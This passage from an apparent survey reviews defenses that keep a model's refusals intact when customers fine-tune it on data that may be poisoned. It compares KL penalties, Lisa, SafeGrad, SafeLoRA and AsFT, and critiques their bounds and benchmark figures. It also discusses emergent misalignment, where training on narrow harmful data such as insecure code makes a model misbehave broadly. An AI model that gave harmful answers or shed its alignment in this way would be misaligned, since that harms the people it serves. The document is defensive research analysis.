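Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose which tokens to constrain by identity rather than position. They found that a KL penalty on all tokens fails to protect refusals when weak and prevents the model from learning the task when strong. Their method, PACT, compares an aligned model with its unaligned base version on harmful requests to identify tokens that the aligned model favors, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the probability of 50 such tokens in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the probability of 50 random tokens had no such effect. During fine-tuning,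 PACT penalizes drift only in the model's preferences among these tokens. They report accuracy comparable to that of undefended fine-tuning on sentiment, news and math tasks. The numbers or labels in a customer's data mostly wouldn't be among the constrained tokens, so the penalty should have little effect on learning them.

### Bounds on the trade-off

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for two strategies. The first minimizes the task loss while keeping the loss on safety data below a limit. In practice, the provider adds $\lambda$ times the safety loss to the task loss, which gives the same loss as data mixing. The second minimizes the task loss while keeping the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the starting model.

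Chen and colleagues measure both kinds of harm as a gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. They compute the safety gap on the data originally used to align the model and the capability gap $G_f$ on the customer's data.

For the strategy that limits the safety loss, they assume that log probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent both the safe answers and the customer's answers exactly. The provider may not have the original alignment data and has to use a substitute. The bound on the safety gap has a term that shrinks as $1/\lambda$, plus terms that grow as the substitute's prompts and answers differ from the original ones. For the customer, the bound is

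$$G_f(\theta) \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\right),$$

where $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, $\hat\mu(x)$ is the distribution of safe answers to it and $\mu_f(x)$ that of the customer's answers. The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets, and a prompt adds to it only if the two sets of answers differ. If the datasets share no prompts, the customer loses nothing.

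That conclusion relies heavily on the second assumption. The proof requires one model to give the customer's answers to every task prompt and the safe answers to every other prompt. It therefore ignores the limits of a small LoRA adapter and any interference between similar prompts. Taken literally, the bound would also be close to zero for most pairs of real datasets, because they rarely share a prompt word for word.

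For the strategy that limits movement in the weights, Chen and colleagues assume that the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance near the starting model. The safety gap can then grow by no more than $L_s\epsilon$. They also assume that the task loss is smooth, with its curvature limited by a constant $L'$, and conclude that

$$G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_0) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'},$$

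where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the starting model. A task whose loss falls steeply from the start is guaranteed a large improvement.

This bound can't hold for every $\epsilon$, since it gives a positive improvement even when $\epsilon = 0$ and the model can't move. The step in the proof requires $\epsilon$ to be at least $\|g\|/L'$. For a smaller $\epsilon$, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only $\epsilon\|g\| - \frac{1}{2}L'\epsilon^2$. In the one-variable example, $\|g\|/L'$ equals $m$, so the full guarantee applies only if the model is allowed to reach the task's optimum.

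In their numerical tests, Chen and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama 2 7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers mostly by GPT-4, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA. As substitute alignment data, they compared two versions of Alpaca, another instruction collection, with identical prompts. GPT-4's answers preserved the alignment better than an older model's, and Orca itself preserved it best, as the theory predicts. When Orca was the alignment data, fine-tuning on code edits left a smaller capability gap than fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. The weight penalty limited the model's capability more than the safety loss did.

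These tests support the general idea that similar prompts with different answers cause conflict. They don't test the bound itself, because Alpaca and Orca overlap in subject but not necessarily in exact prompts. The two datasets also contain almost no refusals. "Safety" here means low loss on Orca's general instructions, and both gaps are losses on training examples, so the results include no harmful scores or task accuracy.

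### KL and its rivals against emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares drift penalties with other defenses on both harmful and harmless data. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security holes, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

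The comparison covers five approaches. Two are drift penalties, KL and LDIFS. Persona vectors are used to push the model's activations toward an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the data. Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose but uses instructions that tell the model it is an evil assistant. Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts from WildGuardMix into the training data.

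Interleaving came in several versions. The basic one picks examples at random. Another scores each example by how much worse a set of deliberately misaligned models predicts the answer than the aligned model does:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the misaligned models' average loss per token, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's, and $\varepsilon$ stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. Many of the top-scoring examples turned out to be refusals, and these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. A refined version, Interleaving++, therefore drops answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. A further version keeps random prompts but has the aligned model write the answers itself.

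Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on subtly harmful code, legal, medical and security answers, with 5,400 examples per dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged the results. The table shows averages across the four datasets, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for KL and 5% added data for interleaving. The last column gives the share of bad answers in the training domain. This is a rough measure of learning, although a provider may want it to fall.

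| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Undefended | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
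| Interleaving, selected | 2.3% | 17.0% | 36.4% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Interleaving, model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment and kept general answers almost as coherent as the starting model's, which benefits customers who use the model for more than one job. It also halved what the model learned from the fine-tuning data. LDIFS had no effect at any of the five strengths tested, so its success with images didn't carry over, and the fact that it didn't harm other tasks is little evidence in its favor.

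Adding more random data increased incoherence, which reached 29.6% with 20% added data. Selecting examples kept it near 17% and removing the refusals kept it near 13%, regardless of how much data was added. Selection had no such advantage on Qwen2.5 32B. With 5% added data, random examples left 7.4% of general answers incoherent, selected examples 10.5%, and Interleaving++ 7.7%. Having the aligned model write the answers lowered the rate to 1.8%, so a provider with a large model might do best to generate its own examples.

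No single strength of the KL penalty suited all four datasets. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the penalty removed 87% of the misalignment caused by the bad code and hardly reduced what the model learned about writing such code. The same strength removed only 48% of the misalignment caused by the medical data and 27% of that caused by the legal data. At $\lambda = 0.3$, misalignment was close to zero on all four datasets, but the penalty also prevented most of the learning.

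### Swapped operators, Faroese and math

For harmless training, Kaczér and colleagues created an arithmetic task with four tiers. Tier 0 uses the ordinary meanings of the operators. Tier 1 swaps plus and times, so that $4 + 2$ is 8 and $8 \times 2$ is 10. Tiers 2 and 3 change the meanings of more operators. They also trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct answer.

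| Defense | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Undefended | 37.00 | 30.00 | 34.30 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| KL | 48.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 44.55 |
| LDIFS | 36.00 | 29.40 | 34.90 | 37.69 | 39.45 |
| Persona vectors | 36.80 | 34.88 | 31.80 | 39.23 | 48.80 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.90 | 34.60 | 33.90 | 38.40 | 43.00 |
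| Interleaving, random | 35.90 | 28.52 | 35.10 | 38.17 | 40.90 |
| Interleaving++ | 37.10 | 36.14 | 32.50 | 38.45 | 40.30 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing in the three tiers with new meanings. Its scores there match the starting model's to the last digit, so its retained gain is zero. On ordinary arithmetic, it did better than the model trained without a defense, which had become slightly worse than the starting model.

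The KL penalty did not hurt performance on Faroese and may have improved it. Its score comes from a single run, but five undefended runs averaged 40.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the three-point gain. Persona vectors raised the score more, to an average of 48.9 over five runs. Perhaps both methods keep the model from fitting the training examples too closely.

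Kaczér and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 1,000 GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each. Without a defense, accuracy averaged over three runs rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, it reached 87.7%, which kept 88% of the gain. Accuracy fell to 78.3% at strength 0.3 and to 61.3% at 1.0, below where it began. Persona vectors left accuracy below the starting point at both their weakest setting (66.0%) and their strongest (38.3%). This is probably because the model has to write its training answers while the persona vector pushes it toward bad behavior, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the customer has already written them.

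Interleaving scored between 88.7% and 93.7% with 1% to 50% added data, and inoculation prompting scored 91.0%. The differences between these and undefended training are too small to interpret. According to the results table, the test used 100 problems, which would give a score near 90% a standard error of about three points, but according to the appendix text it used all 1,319.

The study has other limits, most of which Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the results on harmful data, the operator task and Faroese come from single runs. Repeating part of the judging with GPT-4o changed the scores but not the ranking. The keyword filter for refusals is crude, and they tested few harmless tasks. Differences of two or three points between defenses in the table are too small to rely on, but a fall from about 35 to zero in three separate tiers is unlikely to be due to chance.

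### Is the operator task a fair warning?

In this task, the model must multiply when it sees a plus sign, which few customers would want. This contradicts what the model has learned from an enormous number of examples, and each answer depends on several such contradictions in a row, so the task is close to the worst case for a penalty on changed outputs. Kaczér and colleagues designed it as a stress test, and they call the effect of the KL penalty on real tasks an open question.

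Still, customers do teach models arbitrary conventions. A company might use "priority 1" for its least urgent tickets, or give a familiar symbol a new meaning in its in-house query language. The starting model would confidently give the wrong answer here, as it does with swapped operators. If a provider used the KL penalty by default, these customers could pay for training that has no effect.

A low starting score doesn't show which tasks a KL penalty will block. The starting model scored zero on both Faroese and swapped operators, but the penalty blocked only swapped operators. The Faroese answers are short passages copied from the text, and a model can score zero on an exact-match test by answering in full sentences. Learning to copy the right words may change the model's probabilities much less than learning that $4 + 2$ is 8. A provider could check this before training by measuring the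 probability the starting model assigns to each token of the customer's answers.

The strength of the penalty also makes the result harder to generalize. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the calculation with "6" and "8" predicts that the customer's token should become clearly the more likely one if training runs long enough. A score of zero suggests that the run was too short for the penalized model, or that the penalty was effectively much stronger than 0.1. The penalty could be that strong if the code sums the divergence over all tokens but averages the task loss. Kaczér and colleagues report only this one strength on the operator task, so a weaker penalty might have let the model learn it.

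Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, study how a model picks up hidden traits, such as a fondness for dragons, from another model's seemingly unrelated answers. Their defense holds a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduces it steadily to zero. On worked solutions to GSM8K math problems, five models gained an average of 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, over three runs each. Three of the models did better with the penalty, but Llama 3 8B gained only 27.5 points, 79% of the 34.8 it gained without it.

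Those solutions came from a copy of the same model, so they were already fairly likely under the starting model, and learning them required little of the change that the KL penalty discourages. A customer's own data would usually be less likely under the starting model, so the math results probably understate how much the penalty would reduce accuracy for many customers. The operator task shows that the penalty can block a task completely, but not how often that would happen.

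Relaxing the penalty is a promising way to limit how much learning it prevents. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that an early penalty preserved more learning than a constant one for the same suppression of the trait, and that a late penalty was worse than either. Relaxing it may work less well for safety, because Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which emergent misalignment returned after only a short stretch of training without the penalty.

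## Alternating between customer data and safety data

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), short for "lazy safety alignment", trains the model on safety data for a block of steps, then on the customer's data for another block, and keeps alternating. Within each block, a drift penalty pulls the weights toward their values at the end of the previous block, whereas drift penalties usually pull them toward the starting model throughout training.

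If $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ cycles, the next cycle consists of two problems:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2.$$

The first is the safety block and the second is the customer's block. The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull. In practice, each block runs for a fixed number of steps and doesn't reach the exact minimum. By default, Lisa runs 100 steps on safety data and 900 on customer data, with $\rho = 1$.

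### How task learning gets lost

With the default settings, a tenth of the training steps use safety data, so a run of the same length gives the model 10% fewer updates on the customer's data. To make up for the missing updates, the provider has to run 11% more steps.

A safety block can also undo some of what the previous customer block taught. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) provides some evidence that customer and safety data push a model's weights in different directions. More than 35% of the gradients conflicted during 300 steps of training on both, and harmful examples in the customer data made the conflict worse. But the models tested were base models that still had to learn to refuse. As with data mixing, safety examples should change an already aligned model less.

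The pull also limits how far the model can move in each block. The one-variable example from the previous section shows how this differs from a fixed penalty. Let the task loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - m)^2$ and the safety loss $\frac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, so the task is best served at $m$ and safety at 0. If each block reaches its minimum, the model at the end of the customer's blocks settles at

$$\theta = \frac{s+\rho}{s+\rho+s\rho}\,m.$$

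When the safety loss is flat ($s = 0$), the pull slows learning, but the model eventually reaches $m$ however strong the pull is, because each new block starts closer to $m$. When the two losses conflict equally ($s = 1$), the model settles at $m$ without a pull, so each customer block erases the safety block before it. With a pull of strength $\rho = 1$, it settles at two-thirds of $m$. With a very strong pull, it settles at half of $m$, the best compromise between the two losses.

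With a strong pull, the model also needs many cycles to approach its final position. With $s = 1$ and $\rho = 10$, it covers only 53% of the distance in four cycles and 98% in twenty. A short training run can therefore end well before the model has learned as much as the method would eventually allow.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, if $\rho$ is larger than a bound on the curvature of both losses, the sum of the two losses' gradients converges to zero under Lisa. However, the two gradients are evaluated at different points, the safety gradient at the end of a safety block and the task gradient at the end of a customer block. In the example with $s = \rho = 1$, the model ends up alternating between $m/3$ and $2m/3$. The gradients at those two points cancel, but neither point minimizes the combined loss. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy on held-out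 examples.

### Dividing the steps

For their main experiments, Huang and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and used the same BeaverTails answers in Lisa's safety blocks. The aligned model's harmful score was already about 34% before fine-tuning, so even a perfect defense would probably have left it near that level.

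The table shows results for different splits of each 1,000-step cycle between customer data and safety data. The second column is from runs that alternated without a pull, and the other columns are from runs with $\rho = 1$.

| Safety / customer steps | SST-2 harmful score, no pull | SST-2 harmful score | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 / 0 | 34.0% | 33.8% | 3.56% | 33.8% | 4.3% |
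| 900 / 100 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 94.61% | 35.5% | 18.7% |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2% | 37.1% | 94.50% | 35.3% | 18.2% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0% | 37.9% | 94.38% | 35.4% | 17.3% |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4% | 39.6% | 94.72% | 35.5% | 15.3% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4% | 40.9% | 95.07% | 34.9% | 14.3% |
| 0 / 1000 | 51.6% | 32.0% | 86.01% | 34.0% | 4.2% |

On SST-2, accuracy varied by only 0.7 points, or six of the 872 test sentences, between 100 and 900 customer steps per cycle. A provider could have given most of the steps to safety data and lowered the harmful score by more than five points, with almost no loss of accuracy for a customer with a task this easy.

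Math accuracy rose from 14.3% to 18.7% as the customer's share of the steps fell from 90% to 10%, the opposite of what one would expect. Huang and colleagues describe accuracy as rising with more customer steps on both tasks, which doesn't match their GSM8K figures. Overfitting is one possible explanation. They trained for 50 passes on math, so if every run had the same total number of steps, the most accurate model made about five passes through the customer's data and the least accurate about 45. Each figure seems to come from a single run tested on 1,000 problems, but the trend is steady across five settings, so it probably isn't all chance.

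In the last row, training has no safety blocks, so the pull is always toward the starting model. Math accuracy was 4.2%, no better than the 4.3% of the model that had seen no customer data, even though every training step used the customer's examples.

### Strengthening the pull

Huang and colleagues also varied $\rho$ on SST-2, keeping 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps per cycle:

| Pull strength $\rho$ | Harmful score | Accuracy |
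|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 95.41% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 95.87% |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 96.33% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 95.87% |
| 1 | 40.9% | 95.07% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 94.61% |
| 10 | 36.3% | 94.50% |

Going from no pull to the strongest one lowered the harmful score by 12.7 points and accuracy by 0.9 points. These results suggest that a provider should use a much stronger pull than the default, though a strong pull could reduce accuracy far more on a task that takes longer to learn than SST-2. SST-2 has two possible answers, and most of what the model has to learn is to reply with one of them. The aligned model's 3.56% accuracy in the first row of the previous table is far below the 50% that guessing would score, so it was mostly not giving a label.

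Most of Lisa's protection comes from the pull. Averaged over clean data and four poison ratios up to 30%, undefended training gave a harmful score of 48.3% and an accuracy of 95.3%. Alternating without the pull lowered the harmful score only to 46.1%, while mixing 1,000 of the same safety examples into the training data lowered it to 43.3%. The pull without safety blocks lowered the harmful score to 32.5% but also cut accuracy to 87.0%. The full method gave a harmful score of 39.6% and an accuracy of 94.8%.

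So adding safety blocks to the pull made the model both more harmful and more accurate. The increase in harmfulness is odd for a method that trains on safety data, but it makes sense if switching blocks mainly moves the anchor. The model could then drift further from its starting point, which would help it learn the task but weaken its refusals.

Lisa did not help in this experiment when the customer's data was clean. The harmful score was 34.9% with Lisa and 34.6% without it, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

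### Math and small datasets

*Lisa* (Huang et al., NeurIPS 2024) says in its abstract that the method maintains accuracy on customers' tasks. This holds for SST-2 with 5,000 examples, but the paper's GSM8K results on three models are less favorable. Each cell gives accuracy, with the harmful score in brackets.

| Model | Undefended | Alternation without a pull | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 6.6% (53.8%) | 7.4% (48.0%) | 2.4% (35.0%) |
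| Llama 2 7B | 22.1% (52.3%) | 23.0% (48.0%) | 17.9% (36.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% (46.9%) | 23.4% (43.4%) | 28.0% (36.7%) |

Alternation without a pull did not measurably lower accuracy on any of the three models. Adding the pull lowered it by about five points on OPT and Llama 2. For OPT, that was almost two-thirds of an already very low accuracy. Llama 2 kept 76% of its gain from fine-tuning under Lisa, if its starting score was the 4.3% from the step sweep. However, the sweep gave Lisa only 14.3% accuracy at what should be the same settings, which would reduce the retained gain to 56%. The true figure is therefore quite uncertain, but either would mean a substantial loss for a customer who wants a model that does math.

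Mistral scored higher on math with Lisa than without it, but the score without Lisa may be a poor baseline because Huang and colleagues' alignment stage seems to have damaged the model's math. When they skipped that stage and fine-tuned Mistral directly, it reached 34.6%. Lisa may have let the model recover more of the lost accuracy. On the other tasks, accuracy with Lisa was 2.1 points higher on SST-2, 2.3 lower on AG News and 4.3 lower on open-ended instructions, where the test had only 122 prompts.

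Accuracy also fell more with smaller datasets. On SST-2 with Llama 2, Lisa lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with 5,000 training examples, 1.4 with 3,000, and 3.8 with 1,000. The last drop, from 95.07% to 91.28%, meant the model made almost twice as many mistakes. Alternating without a pull again did not lower accuracy.

The number of cycles probably explains this. With a batch size of 5, twenty passes through 5,000 examples take 20,000 steps, enough for twenty cycles. Twenty passes through 1,000 examples allow only four cycles, so the anchor moves only a few times during training. A provider could shorten the blocks for small uploads, although Huang and colleagues didn't test whether that recovers the accuracy.

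All three models are now old. Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison of defenses, discussed in a later section, uses Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models instead.

### SafeTuneBed's seven tasks

Hossain and colleagues used SafeTuneBed to test Lisa on a wider range of data. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already aligned, and fine-tuned it on seven datasets: SST-2, AG News, GSM8K, dialogue summaries, SQL queries, and two general instruction collections, Alpaca and Dolly. At each poison ratio (0%, 5% and 30%), they compared Lisa with plain LoRA and with Vaccine, a defense that hardens the model during the provider's original alignment.

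Lisa was the most robust of the three at a 30% poison ratio. With plain LoRA, attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, rose from 13% with clean data to over 62%. With Lisa, it rose from 17% to 49%. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca with 30% harmful examples, the average rating was 2.01 with Lisa, 3.53 with plain LoRA and 3.28 with Vaccine.

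On clean data, Lisa was the least safe method, and an honest customer would have been better off with no defense. Attack success was between 12% and 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine, depending on the task, but reached 39% with Lisa. Lisa's harmfulness ratings went as high as 3.04, compared with 2.64 for the other two.

The safety data may be the cause. Hossain and colleagues kept Lisa's original settings except for the block lengths, so the safety blocks presumably used BeaverTails, which made Llama 3 less safe when mixed into the fine-tuning data. Llama 2 7B Chat already refuses firmly, so training on answers that don't refuse could make it less safe too. The original Lisa experiments couldn't have revealed this problem, because Huang and colleagues had aligned their starting model on the same answers. The keyword-based attack success rate may exaggerate the effect, but GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness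 ratings also got worse.

Hossain and colleagues set Lisa's cycle to 750 steps for Alpaca, where one pass through the 50,098 examples at a batch size of 64 takes about 783 steps. The Alpaca run therefore had barely more than one cycle, and the Dolly run had about the same. With so little alternation, Lisa works much like an ordinary drift penalty with a nearly fixed anchor. In the original experiments, a fixed anchor gave the lowest harmful scores and the worst task accuracy.

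SafeTuneBed doesn't show whether performance on the customer's task suffered, because it reports only two general benchmarks, the MMLU exam questions and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations. MMLU accuracy was about 46% with both plain LoRA and Lisa, and MT-Bench scores stayed between 6.8 and 7.0 out of 10. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the defenses preserve general capabilities. It also suggests that the benchmarks give some idea of how well a defense serves the fine-tuning objective, but that doesn't follow.

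An unchanged model would keep its scores on both benchmarks even though it had learned nothing from the customer's data. The original Llama 2 results make a real loss on GSM8K quite plausible here. SafeTuneBed's evaluation procedure includes held-out tests of the customer's own task, such as classification accuracy and word overlap for summaries, but the published results don't include those scores.

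## Restricting updates to chosen directions

A drift penalty on the weights limits changes in every direction, whether or not they endanger the model's refusals. Researchers designed subspace projection to restrict only the part of the update that disturbs safety-related directions in the model's weights or activations. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations, as a flat floor contains every mix of north and east. If the task and safety depend on different directions, the customer's model should lose little accuracy on the task.

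### Gradient surgery in two dimensions

SafeGrad restricts the update at every training step. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient on the customer's data, $g_{\text{task}}$, and another on safety data, $g_{\text{safe}}$. Their safety loss is the KL divergence on safety data from the section on drift penalties. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, a step that lowers the task loss also raises the safety loss, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

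$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

Otherwise it leaves the task gradient alone. The weights then move against $g'_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$, with $\rho = 1$ by default.

Suppose a model has two weights and the safety gradient is $(0, 1)$. A task gradient of $(3, -1)$ conflicts with it, and surgery changes the task gradient to $(3, 0)$. A small step of size $\eta$ would have lowered the task loss by about $\eta(3^2 + 1^2) = 10\eta$. After surgery it lowers the loss by about $9\eta$, or 90% as much. A task gradient of $(1, -3)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, and the step lowers the loss by only about $\eta$, or 10% as much. Both task gradients have the same length, so the difference comes only from the angle $\varphi$ between the task and safety gradients. When they conflict, surgery keeps a fraction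 $1 - \cos^2\varphi$ of the progress on the task.

Adding the safety gradient back hurts task performance more. With $\rho = 1$, the full update is $(3, 1)$ in the first case, which keeps 80% of the progress. In the second case it is $(1, 1)$, which raises the task loss. In practice, the safety gradient is small while the model still answers the safety prompts as it did at the start, so this extra harm should appear mainly after the model has drifted.

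Yi and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradients was 0.02 with clean data, so there was no conflict on average. It was −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with only harmful data. Even at −0.16, removing the conflicting part of the update reduces a step's progress by less than 3%. The removed part can still matter, because it points in a similar direction at every step and would otherwise add up. Removing it is useful when harmful examples cause the conflict, but it also blocks updates in that direction when the task needs them.

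An average can also hide conflicts in individual steps. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, but the average could still be near zero if most conflicts are mild. SafeGrad always cuts the task gradient, whereas *NeuronGuard* picks at random whether to cut the task gradient or the safety gradient. For providers who are aligning a model, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reverses SafeGrad's priority by removing from each safety gradient the part that lies in a subspace of gradients from general-ability data.

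The table gives Yi and colleagues' results, averaged over five poison ratios from 5% to 25%. Each run used 1,000 training examples and 100 safety examples.

| Model and task | Undefended accuracy | SafeGrad accuracy | Undefended harmful score | SafeGrad harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, SST-2 | 94.29% | 93.71% | 49.36% | 4.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B, AG News | 86.73% | 85.91% | 42.00% | 3.86% |
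| Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K | 60.00% | 66.20% | 33.22% | 3.80% |
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 94.73% | 94.52% | 53.06% | 2.92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SST-2 | 95.27% | 94.95% | 45.52% | 5.78% |

The losses in classification accuracy are all below one point. On math, SafeGrad beat undefended training by six points, but Yi and colleagues don't give the starting model's score. Without it, the defended model may have learned more or lost less of what it could already do. The second explanation seems more likely for a 2025 model, which could probably solve many grade-school problems before fine-tuning.

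Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered SST-2 accuracy only from 93.92% to 92.78%. The choice of safety loss affected protection far more. With ten safety examples, the KL version left a harmful score of 4.6%, while ordinary training on written refusals left 31.5%. Gradient surgery alone therefore doesn't explain SafeGrad's low harmful scores.

### SafeLoRA: projecting after training

SafeLoRA needs no safety data and doesn't change the training run. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base version, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, separately for each weight matrix. They treat the directions in $V$ as the safe ones. After ordinary LoRA training has produced an update $\Delta W$, they compute its projection onto those directions:

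$$\hat{C}\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

SafeLoRA replaces the update $\Delta W$ with its projection if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise leaves the update unchanged. With a higher threshold, SafeLoRA projects more matrices, which increases protection but reduces task learning.

There is a difficulty with this formula. Many weight matrices are square, and if $V$ is square and invertible, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues found that the formula did reduce harm, so their matrices were presumably close to singular, or the computed inverse was inaccurate. Their main results use a faster approximation,

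$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This is not a projection. It multiplies the update in each principal direction of $V$ by a factor that depends on how much alignment changed that direction. For a square $V$, the average factor equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001, the average direction shrinks to a thousandth of its size. SafeLoRA may therefore come close to deleting the update in the chosen matrices, except along the few directions that alignment changed most.

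An experiment by Hsu and colleagues fits this reading well. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected every LoRA update. The resulting model scored 1.055 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.058 for the starting model and 4.66 without a defense. Its MT-Bench score was 6.34, compared with 6.31 at the start. Returning a model to its starting point is an excellent result when all the uploaded data is harmful, but an honest customer would lose whatever the projected matrices had learned.

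For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models to summarize dialogues on 1,000 examples, with or without 100 harmful ones. Scores measure word overlap between the models' summaries of 200 test dialogues and reference summaries.

| Model and data | Starting model | Undefended | SafeLoRA | Retained gain | Harmfulness, undefended → SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, clean | 34.00 | 49.57 | 50.96 | 109% | 1.27 → 1.06 |
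| Llama 2 7B, poisoned | 34.00 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 95% | 2.63 → 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, clean | 28.66 | 49.04 | 47.64 | 93% | 1.16 → 1.15 |
| Llama 3 8B, poisoned | 28.66 | 49.37 | 49.04 | 98% | 1.65 → 1.27 |
| Gemma, poisoned | 32.38 | 49.95 | 46.49 | 80% | 3.80 → 2.21 |

SafeLoRA kept most of the gain on both Llama models, but on Gemma it lost a fifth of the gain and still left the model fairly harmful. Small differences in this table mean little, because an appendix lists undefended Llama 2's score as 46.19 instead of 50.66 in what seems to be the same poisoned setting.

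The number of projected matrices also varied. Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the matrices for Llama 2 and 35% for Llama 3. When they raised the harmful share of Llama 2's data to 30% and 50%, they projected 18 and 34 matrices instead of seven. A provider would have to choose a threshold without knowing an upload's poison ratio. *CSULoRA* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing choice with gradual shrinkage. It keeps the part of the update inside the alignment subspace and weakens other directions more if they overlap less with that subspace.

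### AsFT: a penalty outside the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, argue that projecting some layers after training disrupts features that the layers learned together. They use the same difference between aligned and base weights, but apply it as a penalty during training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C_{\text{aligned}})\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

Here $C_{\text{aligned}}$ projects an update onto the alignment direction, so the penalty applies only to the rest of the update. Yang and colleagues chose this rule after moving models' weights in different directions and checking the models' safety. Llama 2 7B's weights could move 13 times farther along the alignment direction than along a direction learned from harmful data before the model became unsafe. Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a narrow basin.

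AsFT's penalty may be less selective than it looks. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.0006 between the alignment direction and updates from harmful training, so more than 99.9999% of such an update's squared length lies outside that direction. They don't report the cosine for harmless training, but in a space with millions of dimensions, almost any update is nearly perpendicular to one chosen direction. If a customer's update is also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, AsFT's penalty is practically the same as the ordinary weight penalty $\lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$.

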